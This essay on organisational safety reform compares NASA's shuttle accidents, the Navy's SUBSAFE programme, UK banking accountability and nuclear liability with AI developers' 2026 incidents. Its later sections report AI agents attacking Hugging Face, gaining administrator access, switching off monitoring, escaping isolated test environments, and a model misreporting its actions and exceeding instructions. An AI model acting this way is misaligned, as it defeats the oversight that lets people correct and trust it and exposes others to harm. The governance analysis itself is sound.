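An accountant can apply the spending rule without knowing anything about the models, and the rule avoids the question of when a retrained model counts as a new one. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest that a covered company could report regularly on any major new abilities or dangerous tendencies it has found across all the models it is training, storing or using, and report big decisions between those regular reports. An inspector could also examine dangers that don't come from a single model, such as a disloyal employee, a stolen design, or hundreds of small models working together.

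A company might try to avoid the rule by splitting its research among several subsidiaries, each spending $900 million. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and banking regulators already know how to treat such subsidiaries as one company, and that the split would be obvious when only five to ten American firms are at the frontier. They find the small firm in the last row harder to address. If dangerous abilities spread to cheap models, a rule for big spenders will miss many of the people who could misuse them. They admit they don't have a very good answer, though they suggest making critical infrastructure harder to attack.

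The proposal also doesn't specify what the inspector should do inside the company. She could just read the company's disclosures, or she could have powers like those of the NRC, whose inspectors are always present at nuclear plants. Reading disclosures requires less knowledge of the models, but it makes her more dependent on what the company chooses to tell her. The FAA regulated Boeing as an organisation, and it still needed someone to tell it that MCAS could now move the tail four times as far.

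## Why organisations are slow to change

An inspector can show an organisation what it is doing wrong, but its own people have to make the changes. After the space shuttle Challenger broke up in 1986, a presidential commission gave NASA detailed advice. NASA followed much of it and replaced many of the managers involved. But in 2003 it lost another shuttle, Columbia, and investigators blamed largely the same organisational faults. The US Navy has had more success with a reform it began in 1963, after one of its submarines sank.

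### How damaged O-rings became normal

Two solid-fuel booster rockets helped lift each shuttle. Workers assembled the boosters from segments and sealed each joint with two rubber rings, called O-rings, to keep hot gas from escaping. The gas wasn't supposed to harm the rings, but after several flights engineers found that it had eaten into them.

The engineers concluded that the joint could tolerate the damage, partly because they expected the second ring to hold if the first failed. When similar damage appeared on later flights, they took it as a sign that the joint was behaving as predicted. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) compares their experience to an elastic waistband that stretched to fit each larger deviation. Suppose engineers always accept damage up to one and a half times the worst they have seen. No single increase in the limit looks reckless.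 But if the first damaged ring has lost 10 per cent of its thickness, and later damage reaches each new limit, the limit rises to 15 per cent, then 23, 34, 51 and 76, and passes 100 at the sixth step.

In January 1985 a shuttle took off after three unusually cold nights on the launch pad. Gas got past the first ring in a joint and reached the second. Engineers realised they needed data on how cold affected the rings, but they thought such weather was unlikely to return, and nobody hurried to collect the data.

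The sociologist Diane Vaughan calls this process the normalisation of deviance. She argues in *System Effects* that NASA's staff followed the rules and believed they had done everything possible for safety. A flight with little or no damage often followed one with damage, so engineers thought they had solved the problem. Managers also had a schedule to keep, and funding from Congress depended partly on keeping it. They stopped flights for obvious threats, such as a cracked fuel duct, but not for a fault the shuttle seemed to survive.

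Senior reviewers didn't step in because they relied on the project's own engineers for information, and the analysis got shorter at each level of review. Vaughan calls this structural secrecy, meaning that an organisation's structure can obscure a danger even when nobody is hiding it.

The presidential commission led by William Rogers put more weight on missing information. It thought managers would very probably have called off Challenger's launch if they had known all the facts. Vaughan replies that everyone at NASA knew about the O-rings and that the problem was how they judged the risk. If she is right, sending more reports to senior managers would not have been enough.

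The events of the evening before the launch support her on this point. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, knew that the next morning would be colder than any previous launch and recommended a delay during a 34-person conference call. NASA's booster manager, Lawrence Mulloy, knew about the damaged rings but still objected, asking "when do you want me to launch, next April?" The engineers had no figures on the effect of cold. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, they had to prove that the launch was unsafe, which is the reverse of what a safety case requires. Thiokol's managers then left the call, voted without the engineers, and withdrew the recommendation. No safety staff took part because nobody had thought to call them. Challenger broke up 73 seconds after take-off, killing all seven people on board.

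### One in 100 or one in 100,000

Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission that investigated the Challenger accident, asked NASA's staff how likely they were to lose a shuttle. His *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* reports that working engineers put the chance at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. If the managers were right, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for about 300 years and expected to lose only one.

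The 24 flights before Challenger couldn't show whether the engineers' or the managers' estimate of the risk was right. At the engineers' figure of 1 in 100, the chance of 24 safe flights in a row is 0.99²⁴, or 79 per cent. The full record is more informative. NASA flew 135 missions and lost two of them before it retired the shuttle in 2011. The chance of at least two losses is about 39 per cent on the engineers' figure and about one in a million on the managers'.

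Feynman also estimated the risk from failures nobody had yet seen. The shuttle's main engines had run for about 250,000 seconds in total and had failed seriously perhaps 16 times. Most of the problems appeared in the first half of that time, but three appeared in the second half. He therefore thought it reasonable to expect at least one more surprise in the next 250,000 seconds, even without knowing what it would be. An engine runs for about 500 seconds per mission, so that is one surprise in 500 uses. The managers' figure for the engines, again 1 in 100,000, made such a surprise very unlikely.

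Managers had also misread the evidence about the O-rings. In an experiment, a ring had failed only when cut three times as deep as the erosion on an earlier flight, and officials called this "a safety factor of three". Feynman compared the ring to a bridge beam that cracks a third of the way through under its expected load. The bridge has no safety factor, even if it is still standing, because the beam was never supposed to crack.

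The gap between the two estimates is slight evidence against Vaughan's account, in which most of NASA believed the shuttle was safe. Engineers who fully shared that belief are unlikely to have put the risk at 1 in 100. But Feynman questioned them after the accident, which may have made them more pessimistic.

### What NASA changed

NASA grounded the shuttle for 32 months. It reviewed its lists of critical parts, began recording all anomalies, and let working engineers attend every level of the pre-launch review. It also transferred the managers responsible for the flawed decisions or let them take early retirement, and appointed new directors at three space centres.

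| Change after Challenger | Situation by 2003 |
|---|---|
| A redesigned booster joint | It had caused no further accident |
| A safety office in Washington with authority over all NASA's safety staff | NASA had created the office without the authority, and safety staff elsewhere still got money from the projects they checked |
| Control of the shuttle moved from Houston to Washington | NASA had moved it back to Houston |
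| A flight schedule that matched NASA's resources | Managers were working towards a fixed date for completing part of the space station |
| New managers | They accepted damage from falling foam much as their predecessors had accepted damaged O-rings |

The technical repair made after the Challenger accident lasted, but most of the organisational changes didn't. Over the decade before the Columbia accident, the shuttle programme's budget lost 40 per cent of its purchasing power. NASA handed much of the work, including safety checks, to contractors and cut the number of mandatory inspections by more than half. In 1999 a review team warned that managers were again using past success to justify more risk. Two years later a senior NASA official testified that the shuttle's risk had fallen by more than a factor of five.

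In 2002, outside advisers suggested that NASA require three "keys" for each launch, one of them held by an independent safety body that could refuse to use it. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that NASA still had no safety organisation with that independence.

The space shuttle Columbia took off on 16 January 2003. About 82 seconds later, a large piece of insulating foam came off its fuel tank and hit the left wing. Foam had damaged shuttles so often that managers thought of it as a maintenance problem. A large piece had hit a booster on an earlier launch the previous October, and managers had put off the deadline for dealing with the problem until after Columbia's flight.

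Engineers wanted the Defense Department to take pictures of Columbia's damaged wing. Managers cancelled the first request and apologised to the department because staff hadn't used the proper channels. They then asked the engineers to show a "mandatory need" for the pictures, but the engineers needed the pictures to show this. Safety staff attended the meetings this time, but they just listened and agreed. On 1 February, hot gas entered the wing as Columbia returned to Earth, and the shuttle broke up, killing all seven astronauts.

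The board concluded that NASA's problems could not be solved "simply by retirements, resignations, or transferring personnel". This is good evidence that new managers can repeat old mistakes. The chapter that compares the two accidents isn't independent support for Vaughan's theory, though, because she largely wrote it, according to *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight*. NASA also never gave the new safety office the authority that the Rogers Commission wanted, so nobody knows whether that reform would have worked. The changes NASA did make may have done some good, since it lost one shuttle in the first 25 flights and one in the next 88, but two losses are too few to show a trend.

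### The Navy after Thresher

The submarine USS Thresher sank during a deep test dive on 10 April 1963, with 129 people on board. The exact cause is still unknown. According to *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan* (Sullivan, 2003), the Navy's best guess is that a pipe joint failed, seawater flooded the engine room, and spray shorted out electrical equipment, which shut down the reactor and left the submarine without propulsion. The crew tried to rise by blowing water out of the ballast tanks, but ice probably blocked the air pipes.

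The submarine Thresher had about 3,000 pipe joints of the suspect type. During its last stay in the shipyard, inspectors could test them only if the work didn't delay the submarine. They tested 145 and found that 14 per cent were substandard. If the rest were similar, more than 400 were substandard in total. The Navy had enough data to see the danger, but it put the schedule ahead of inspection.

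Less than two months after the sinking, the Navy created a programme called SUBSAFE with only two aims: to keep water out and to make sure the submarine can get back to the surface if water gets in. Other programmes deal with fires, weapons and reactors. The Navy uses diagrams to mark every part that matters to those two aims, and SUBSAFE's rules cover only those parts.

For each of these submarine parts, workers must keep signed records of the design, material, fabrication and tests. If the record for a weld is missing, the weld doesn't count as safe, however well the welder did it. Repairs also need records. A mechanic must have paperwork to open a pipe covered by these rules, and must record how he restored it. Auditors check each new or overhauled submarine before it goes to sea. They also audit the shipyards, contractors and headquarters offices that do the work.

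In the submarine programme, three offices share control. A manager looks after cost and schedule, a technical authority sets requirements and decides on exceptions, and a safety office runs audits. Each takes part in certifying a submarine and can stop the process until its objection is resolved. At NASA, the shuttle's managers controlled both the engineering and the safety work, and could waive requirements more easily.

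Sullivan counts 16 American submarines lost outside combat between 1915 and 1963, about one every three years. In the next 40 years the Navy lost only one, USS Scorpion in 1968, which was not SUBSAFE-certified. DVIDS, a US military news service, reports that the Navy has never lost a certified submarine.

The older rate slightly overstates the programme's success, because most of the 16 submarines sank before 1945. Between the Second World War and SUBSAFE, the Navy lost three submarines in 18 years, including Thresher. At that rate it would have lost six or seven in the next 40 years, and the chance of losing no more than one would have been about 1 per cent, so luck is a poor explanation. Better navigation and other design improvements probably explain some of the change, but the Navy's record is still much stronger evidence than the shuttle's.

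SUBSAFE's narrow focus on flooding means that it doesn't protect submarines from other dangers, such as fire. In 2012 a shipyard worker set fire to USS Miami, and the Navy scrapped the submarine because repairs would have been too expensive.

### Why SUBSAFE lasted

SUBSAFE suffered from some of the same complacency as NASA. In the mid-1980s the Navy reviewed the programme after a series of faults and found that staff were beginning to treat standards as goals rather than requirements. But the Navy learned this from its own audits rather than from the loss of a submarine, and it tightened the programme. NASA had no safety office independent enough to get such a finding acted on.

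The Navy probably also benefited from keeping control of the requirements separate from project management. A manager who is late and over budget has a reason to relax a rule, so someone else makes that decision. The Columbia board found a similar arrangement in the US Air Force, which has the independent Aerospace Corporation check its rockets before launch. About 2.9 per cent of those launches failed, compared with 14.6 per cent of commercial ones, though other differences between the rockets and missions may explain part of the gap.

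The Navy also makes staff remember Thresher. In yearly training, they listen to a recording of a submarine's hull collapsing and are told that people were dying as it happened. A sister programme for naval reactors had taught more than 5,000 people about Challenger by 2003, while NASA wasn't using its own accidents to train new engineers. Forty Navy staff were visiting the Kennedy Space Center to compare safety methods the week Columbia launched.

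But the Navy had an easier problem in one important respect, because it already knew what sinks submarines. The U.S. Navy's *USS Thresher SSN 593* reports that ships had rammed two of its submarines in the 1920s, that another had flooded in 1939, and that a fourth was crushed in 1941 when it went below its test depth. The Navy also knew about some of Thresher's own dangers. The U.S. Naval Institute says that Hyman Rickover, who ran the nuclear propulsion programme, testified that the procedure for Thresher's 1961 deep dive had been unsafe until he had it changed.

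Engineers could therefore write down what a pipe had to withstand and test whether it did. SUBSAFE is mainly a way to make people do what they already know they should. It is much less clear how the Navy would have certified submarines if nobody had understood why they sank.

### What the theories predict

The sociologist Charles Perrow was more pessimistic about reform. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), he argued that serious accidents are bound to happen in systems where the parts interact in ways nobody can fully foresee and a problem in one part spreads before anyone can intervene. A chemical plant can have both features. A university has many unexpected interactions, but if a lecturer falls ill, there is usually time to find a replacement. Perrow would expect an extra safeguard to add new interactions and possibly cause new accidents, so he preferred to simplify a system, slow it down or,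 in the worst cases, abandon it.

Researchers at Berkeley, including Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts, studied organisations that seemed to do better than Perrow's theory predicted, such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control. These high-reliability organisations train constantly, keep spare capacity, welcome bad news and let junior staff act in an emergency. On a carrier, a junior sailor who sees a danger on deck can stop a landing. If the researchers are right, a redesign can succeed, but only while leaders keep funding it. However, the Berkeley group mostly chose organisations with good records, so it couldn't easily tell whether other organisations had the same habits but bad records.

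The political scientist Scott Sagan tested both theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using the history of American nuclear weapons. He found many more close calls than he expected. This should have been an easy case for the high-reliability researchers, because the military had money, discipline and several layers of protection, its leaders badly wanted to avoid an accidental war, and none had happened.

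During the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, a guard in Duluth, Minnesota, mistook a bear climbing a fence for an intruder and set off a sabotage alarm. At an airfield in Wisconsin, faulty wiring turned the alarm into an order for nuclear-armed fighters to take off, and an officer drove onto the runway to stop them.

A safeguard could itself be dangerous. The Air Force kept a bomber circling over its warning radar at Thule in Greenland, so that the crew could report whether losing contact with the radar meant an attack. In 1968 one of these bombers, carrying nuclear weapons, crashed a few miles from the base. If it had hit the radar, the Air Force could have lost contact with both at once, as it would have in a Soviet attack.

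Sagan concluded that Perrow's theory explained this history better. He also found that organisations learned slowly, because people had reasons to hide mistakes that could hurt their careers or their service. The high-reliability side can answer that the safeguards worked, since every close call ended safely. That is partly true, but one of those outcomes depended on an officer in a car, which is not a reliable safeguard.

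The psychologist James Reason gave a different explanation for repeated failures in *Human error* (2000), contrasting a person approach, which blames whoever made the mistake, with a system approach, which changes the conditions that made it likely. If a nurse picks the wrong one of two nearly identical bottles, a hospital can dismiss her or make the bottles look different. If it only dismisses her, Reason would expect her replacement to make the same mistake eventually. The risk of the system approach is that nobody takes responsibility, and the Columbia board insisted that individuals were still accountable for their actions.

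In *Structural Inertia and Organizational Change* (1984), Michael Hannan and John Freeman argued that customers and investors prefer organisations that do the same thing reliably, so the survivors tend to have fixed routines that are hard to change. An organisation that changes something central, such as its purpose or who holds authority, is temporarily more likely to close. The Columbia board made a similar point about accidents, noting that errors become more likely at first, while old and new ways of working compete. Hannan and Freeman thought that industries change mainly when new organisations replace old ones, which couldn't happen with the shuttle because NASA had no competitor.

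| Theory | Expected result of a redesign | Fit with NASA | Fit with SUBSAFE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal accidents | New safeguards bring new ways to fail | Weak: both accidents came from a fault that engineers had seen many times | Weak, though the narrow scope kept the programme fairly simple |
| High reliability | It works while leaders support it | Good: the reforms decayed as money ran short | Good |
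| System approach | New staff will fail if the conditions stay the same | Good | Good: the Navy changed how everyone worked |
| Structural inertia | Central practices change slowly, if at all | Good: managers changed, but schedule pressure returned | Mixed: the Navy began within two months, then amended its rules 37 times in 11 years |

High-reliability theory fits both cases, but it would fit almost any outcome, because one can always say afterwards that leaders did or didn't support the reform. Reason's approach makes a prediction that is easier to disprove, that replacing people won't be enough, and NASA's experience supports it.

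### California's case against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents. CNA's *California sues OpenAI over AI models’ cyberattacks on Hugging Face, other companies* quotes his allegation that the attack was the predictable result of a culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability". He called the attack "only one of 80 known incidents".

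International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI told Bonta's office it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. That figure counts losses of control, not confirmed cyberattacks. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI's models accessed non-public data from Australian government websites in June, and that agents gained administrator-level access to critical systems inside the company. No court has yet ruled on any of the claims.

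In Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri objects that California's suit appears to single out the company for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He says OpenAI takes misalignment seriously, and points to the reports it has published and the safeguards it has strengthened since July.

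California wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. It also wants penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If the court counted each of the 80 incidents as one violation, each defendant would pay $200,000, which would hardly affect OpenAI's decisions. The court might count violations differently, but an order to change how the company tests its models would probably matter more.

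Pusateri's reply weakens the claim that OpenAI's culture is the main cause. Anthropic and Meta have had similar incidents, so if their cultures differ from OpenAI's, something all three share may explain more than culture does. Competition is an obvious candidate, since each of them loses customers if it falls behind. At NASA, pressure from tight budgets and schedules outlasted several sets of managers. This is little comfort to the public, because a problem that every developer has is harder to escape than one company's bad habits.

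### Drift and reform at OpenAI

Before the Hugging Face attack, what some OpenAI staff had noticed didn't reach the managers who restarted the tests, which resembles the structural secrecy Vaughan describes. The public record has less evidence of normalisation, which at NASA took years and left behind reviews that declared the damage acceptable.

The 80 incidents could provide that evidence. If most of them happened before July, and staff recorded each as minor because the last had done no harm, OpenAI would look a lot like NASA. If OpenAI found most of them when it searched its old records after July, the number may partly reflect a more careful search. The aviation reports had the same ambiguity. The dates, and what staff wrote about each incident at the time, would help settle this, and the lawsuit may reveal them.

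OpenAI's reforms give some support to each theory. It changed its testing rules within weeks, as Hannan and Freeman would expect of a young company, since they thought inertia grows with age. But monitoring and isolation don't change its central aim of building and selling more capable models. In October, OpenAI reported that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and switch monitoring off, a discovery California cites in its suit. Perrow's followers could point to this because the safeguard had become one more thing for the agents to interact with, though it may also just have been badly protected.

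OpenAI has adopted one practice that the high-reliability researchers would approve of. In September it published a framework for disclosing incidents, in which it promises to lean towards disclosure "even when significance is uncertain". CNA notes that AI companies had often disclosed agent breakouts weeks or months late, in some cases only after outside researchers had found them.

None of this shows whether the reforms will last. ITPro attributes OpenAI's agreements with outside evaluators partly to political pressure, which tends to fade. The Columbia board describes organisations spending money on safety after a public failure, then drifting back to old habits once the crisis has passed. This drift can take a long time to become visible. In 1996, eight years after the shuttle returned to flight, NASA's safety panel concluded that handing the shuttle to a single contractor hadn't created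 unacceptable risks. Three years later, another team found that the desire to cut costs was eroding NASA's ability to manage risk.

NASA's decline was visible in ordinary figures, such as the number of inspections and safety staff. OpenAI's monitoring is expensive, and managers in a hurry will be tempted to make exceptions. Outsiders could watch for a similar decline if OpenAI published how many exceptions it grants, who approves them, and how often staff miss the deadline for pausing work after a serious alert.

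## What changing the decision-makers can achieve

NASA replaced many of the managers involved in the Challenger accident, and their successors made much the same mistake with Columbia. But individuals can sometimes change an organisation's course quickly. In the second half of 2026, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic stopped or delayed work on their most capable models several times, though no law required them to. The effect of such choices depends on how long they last and whether competitors make them too.

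### Five ways to move a manager

Suppose the hospital's booking agent still has the tool that can erase a clinic's whole list. The clinic manager keeps putting off the repair because it would take the agent out of service for a week. The safety officer could persuade her, or the hospital's board could replace her. A law could make her personally answerable for the agent, or make the hospital pay for any harm it does. The clerks could refuse to work with the agent until somebody repairs it.

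| Method | How soon it can work | How it can come undone |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | Days | The manager changes her mind |
| Replacement | Days to months | The board brings her back, or her successor faces the same pressures |
| Personal duty | Years to pass a law, then from a manager's first day | Parliament or the regulator relaxes the rules |
| Liability | Years to pass a law, then as soon as managers expect to pay | Lawmakers lower the limit, or the hospital runs out of money |
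| Staff pressure | Days to months | The clerks leave or lose interest |

The fast methods are quick to adopt and easy to reverse because only a few people have to agree. The methods also differ in how much anyone needs to know about the danger. The safety officer has to describe a danger before she can persuade the manager to deal with it, but a law can make the manager or the hospital answer for failures that nobody has described.

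### Senior managers in British banks

After the financial crisis of 2008, British regulators struggled to hold individual bankers responsible. Taxpayers had to rescue the bank HBOS, but the regulator fined only one of its executives. In 2013 a parliamentary commission complained that senior bankers could escape blame because so many people shared each decision. Parliament responded with the Senior Managers Regime, which began for banks in March 2016. According to the FCA's *Senior Managers and Certification Regime Banking Stocktake Report*, it began for insurers in December 2018 and for other financial firms in December 2019.

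Two regulators run the UK's Senior Managers and Certification Regime. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, oversees the soundness of banks and insurers, and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) oversees how firms behave. One or both must approve anyone who takes a top job, such as chief executive or head of risk. The firm writes a statement of what each senior manager is responsible for, and a map showing how the responsibilities fit together, so that every important area has an owner. If the firm breaks a rule in a manager's area and she didn't take reasonable steps to prevent it, the regulator can fine or ban her. The firm itself must certify every year that less senior staff who could still do serious harm are fit for their jobs.

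The regime can cover unknown failure modes because it assigns managers to areas of the business instead of to particular failures. In April 2018 the bank TSB moved its customers to a new computer system, and many of them couldn't use their accounts. Five years later the PRA fined TSB's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 for accepting a supplier's assurance that it was ready without checking well enough. The regulator didn't have to show that he should have predicted those faults.

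The "reasonable steps" standard still gives a manager a defence when a failure is new, because she can say no sensible person would have guarded against it. The original law would have made her prove that she had taken reasonable steps, much as a safety case puts the burden of proof on the builder. The government dropped that provision before it took effect, so the regulator has to prove that she did not take them.

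Few cases have ended in public fines. In the best-known case, the two regulators fined Jes Staley, then chief executive of Barclays, £642,430 in 2018 for trying to identify an anonymous whistleblower. The small number of fines could mean that managers behave well or that regulators rarely pursue them. Simmons & Simmons' *PRA Report* (2020) notes that the PRA regards the regime mainly as a tool for supervising firms, and accepts that cases take a long time. Supervisors may not need to fine a named manager if they can ask her to explain a problem.

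The PRA's own review, the Bank of England's *Evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime* (2020), was favourable. According to Regulation Tomorrow's piece of the same title (2020), the review found that senior people were taking more responsibility for their actions and that firms and the PRA could hold them to account more easily. About 95 per cent of the 120 firms surveyed reported a positive effect on individual behaviour. Reid's *Evaluating the outcomes of SMCR* objects that 120 is less than a tenth of the roughly 1,500 firms the PRA regulates.

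The size of the survey is a minor problem, because a random sample of 120 would still put the true share above roughly 90 per cent. A bigger problem is that the firms were describing their own behaviour to their own regulator. The survey also can't show whether banks now take fewer dangerous risks. Some managers were less enthusiastic when the trade body UK Finance asked them. Its *SMCR* reports that managers understood how regulators could hold them responsible, but that some thought the rules had made people focus on recording decisions at the expense of the wider culture. The Nimrod safety case had a similar weakness.

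In 2026 the regulators made the regime lighter. The FCA's *PS26/6* (2026) lists changes to criminal record checks, cover for absent managers and responsibility maps, most of them in force since 24 April. The UK government's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026) also sets out a shorter deadline for approving new managers. Lewis Silkin's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026) records that in July 2025 the government had gone further and proposed repealing the sections of the Act that contain the yearly certificates. The first changes took nine months and three public consultations. The PRA's *PS12/26* (2026) describes wide support for streamlining the regime without undermining its benefits. Regulation Tomorrow's *FCA and PRA finalise rules on SMCR Phase 1 reforms* (2026) says the FCA expected to consult on a second round of changes later in 2026.

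A similar law for AI could require each developer to name one person who is accountable for the containment of its tests. Before OpenAI restarted its tests in July 2026, such a manager would have had a strong reason to find out why the agents had knocked out an internal service. But a regulator would find it harder to judge whether a manager had taken reasonable steps in AI than in banking, because AI developers have few settled practices to compare the manager's actions with.

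### Paying for accidents nobody foresaw

Liability can apply even when every manager took reasonable steps. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 sets out who pays for a nuclear accident in the United States. Each plant's owner buys private insurance, which covered $500 million in 2024. If the damage exceeds that, the owners of all the country's reactors pay up to about $166 million per reactor. With 95 reactors, the total is roughly $16 billion, and Congress has to decide what to do about any damage beyond that.

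After a large enough release of radiation, a reactor's owner can't defend itself by showing it was careful. Victims must show that the radiation harmed them, but they needn't explain how the reactor failed or prove that anyone should have expected it. This rule has never had a real test. The NRC decided that the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island wasn't serious enough to trigger it, though insurers still paid about $71 million in claims and costs.

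Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, point out that a limit on what the industry pays doesn't limit the harm. It can also weaken the reason to prevent it. Suppose a safety measure cuts the chance of an accident by Δq, the accident would do damage D, and the most a payer could lose is L. The measure then saves the payer an average of

Δq × min(D, L)

If the measure costs $30 million and cuts the chance of a $200 billion accident by 1 in 1,000, it prevents an average of $200 million of damage and is well worth buying. But it saves the industry an average of only $16 million, because the industry would never pay more than $16 billion for an accident. The reactor's owner saves an average of about $166,000 in payments to victims. The owner has other reasons to be careful, because it would lose an expensive reactor and because the other owners, who would make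 most of the industry's payments, inspect its plant through INPO.

Removing the cap wouldn't solve the problem. Japanese law put no limit on what TEPCO owed after the Fukushima accident, and the company was liable whether or not it had been careless. The cost came to more than 20 trillion yen, far more than TEPCO could pay, and the state took control of the company in 2012. Shareholders sued the people who had made the decisions, and in 2022 a Tokyo court ordered four former executives to pay the company about 13 trillion yen, which they could never have done. An appeal court overturned the order in 2025, ruling that the executives hadn't had enough grounds to foresee the tsunami, despite the calculation TEPCO's engineers had made in 2008.

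AI developers could face the same problem at lower levels of damage if they are small or have borrowed heavily. Requiring them to buy insurance would guarantee some compensation and give insurers a reason to inspect them. But insurers can't easily price a failure that nobody has described, which is partly why Congress had to help the nuclear industry in 1957. Kierans and colleagues suggest rewarding a developer with a liability cap if a federal body certifies its safety practices. This would benefit the public overall only if the certificate were hard to get.

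Ordinary American negligence law already applies to AI, though victims usually have to show that the developer was careless. Kierans and colleagues cite a 1932 case about a tugboat without a working radio. Most tugs had none, but the court blamed the owner because a radio cost little compared with the cargo it could have saved. An AI developer that left its tests unmonitored therefore couldn't defend itself just by showing that its rivals did the same.

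### What the executives stopped in 2026

| Announcement | What stopped or moved | Stated reason | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 18 August | Two weeks of reinforcement learning on models meant for release, and the largest planned run | The Hugging Face attack, and signs that Astra might be at the Critical level | The largest run resumed on 28 August |
| OpenAI, late September | Training, testing and tool use for its most capable models | A model in training had reached the internet on 20 September | Training and internal use resumed on 1 October |
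| OpenAI, 28 September | The October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | The model misreported its actions and exceeded its instructions | OpenAI kept the base model for later versions |
| Anthropic, 30 November | Pretraining of its next model, from November to January | Time to protect the weights and improve alignment | The company may extend the delay |

During the August pause, OpenAI delayed its largest training run but continued smaller training runs and tests, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Right after the Hugging Face attack, the company had also stopped using frontier models in its research clusters for any work that could run code or reach the internet. It then restored that work gradually, giving priority to safety and alignment research. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) adds that OpenAI presented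 the measures as both a response to the attack and part of a general tightening of standards.

Twenty-three days after the largest run resumed, a model in training reached the internet through a configuration error, so the first pause had left at least one route open. During the second pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out. OpenAI said the agents escaped their isolated environments, moved between systems and reached the live internet, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that one of the flaws was in Brotli, a widely used compression program. Brotli's developers had corrected the source code in February, before anyone knew the error was a security risk, but hadn't released a new version.

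A pause is much more useful when staff spend it looking for unknown failures like these than when they wait. But OpenAI decided for itself when it had found enough. It resumed training on 1 October and told the public on 23 October, so outsiders had no chance to object before the restart.

Withholding GPT-6.1 Astra was probably an easier decision. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authority and describing its work to users. Customers don't want a model with those faults either. OpenAI also still had a new product to sell, having released GPT-6 Astra less than a month earlier. thezvi reports that Sam Altman called the decision part of the "normal course" of business. The case doesn't show what OpenAI would do if customers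 wanted a model that its safety staff considered dangerous. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* says the company will look for the cause and train later models to behave better.

Anthropic's six-week delay is stronger evidence that an executive can put safety first, because no incident forced it. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quotes Amodei as saying that six weeks is "very substantial" when American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Infocom reports that Anthropic has moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and plans to move more than 100 others. These moves may matter more than the delay, since waiting alone doesn't protect model weights.

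The delay doesn't seem to have frightened investors. Anthropic had first sold shares to the public on 19 November, and WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that they rose 15.9 per cent on the day it announced the delay. Share prices move for many reasons, so the rise doesn't prove that the delay cost Anthropic nothing, but it makes it harder for another chief executive to claim that investors would never allow a delay.

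### A dropped pledge and a failed dismissal

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, committed the company to pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. The version that took effect on 24 February 2026 removed that pledge. According to Semafor, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The company still delayed a model nine months after the new version took effect.

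Anthropic can argue that the old pledge might have harmed the public by handing the lead to somebody less careful. But with the pledge, outsiders could say in advance when the company ought to stop, and complain if it carried on. They now have to rely on its leaders' judgement. Amodei writes that if the company stopped believing it was possible to build AI safely, "we would stop", but he doesn't say what evidence would change his mind.

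OpenAI's history shows that a formal power to replace someone can be weak. On 17 November 2023 its board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. The board controlled the company through a nonprofit and had the legal right to dismiss him. Within days, more than 700 of about 770 employees had threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, unless the directors brought him back and resigned. He returned within five days, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left the board.

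A law firm that reviewed the chief executive's dismissal for the company concluded in 2024 that it resulted from a breakdown of trust, not from concern about product safety or the pace of development, although people often describe it as a fight between safety and profit. Whatever the cause, the directors could dismiss him but could not replace the staff and investors who wanted him. The same threat to leave could have defeated the directors if they had been trying to stop a dangerous training run.

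### Why one careful company may not be enough

Suppose two companies each choose whether to slow down or race. In each cell of the table, the first number is company A's payoff and the second is company B's.

| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B slows, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by slowing. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 1 by slowing. A therefore does better by racing whatever B does, and the same is true for B. They both race and get 2 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had slowed. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

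Now suppose A appoints a chief executive who will slow down whatever B does. A's payoff falls from 2 to 1 and B's rises from 2 to 4. The new executive has changed her company's behaviour but also strengthened B, which is still racing. This is roughly the fear behind Anthropic's condition that it must have a lead before it pauses.

A penalty of 2 for racing changes the best choice for both companies.

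| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows** | 3, 3 | 1, 2 |
| **A races** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

Slowing is now better for A whether B slows (3 against 2) or races (1 against 0), and the same is true for B. If inspectors always caught a company that raced, any penalty above 1 would be enough. If they catch it with probability d, the average penalty is 2d, which is above 1 only if they catch it more than half the time. A company that can hide a training run from inspectors may still race, no matter how many executives have signed an agreement.

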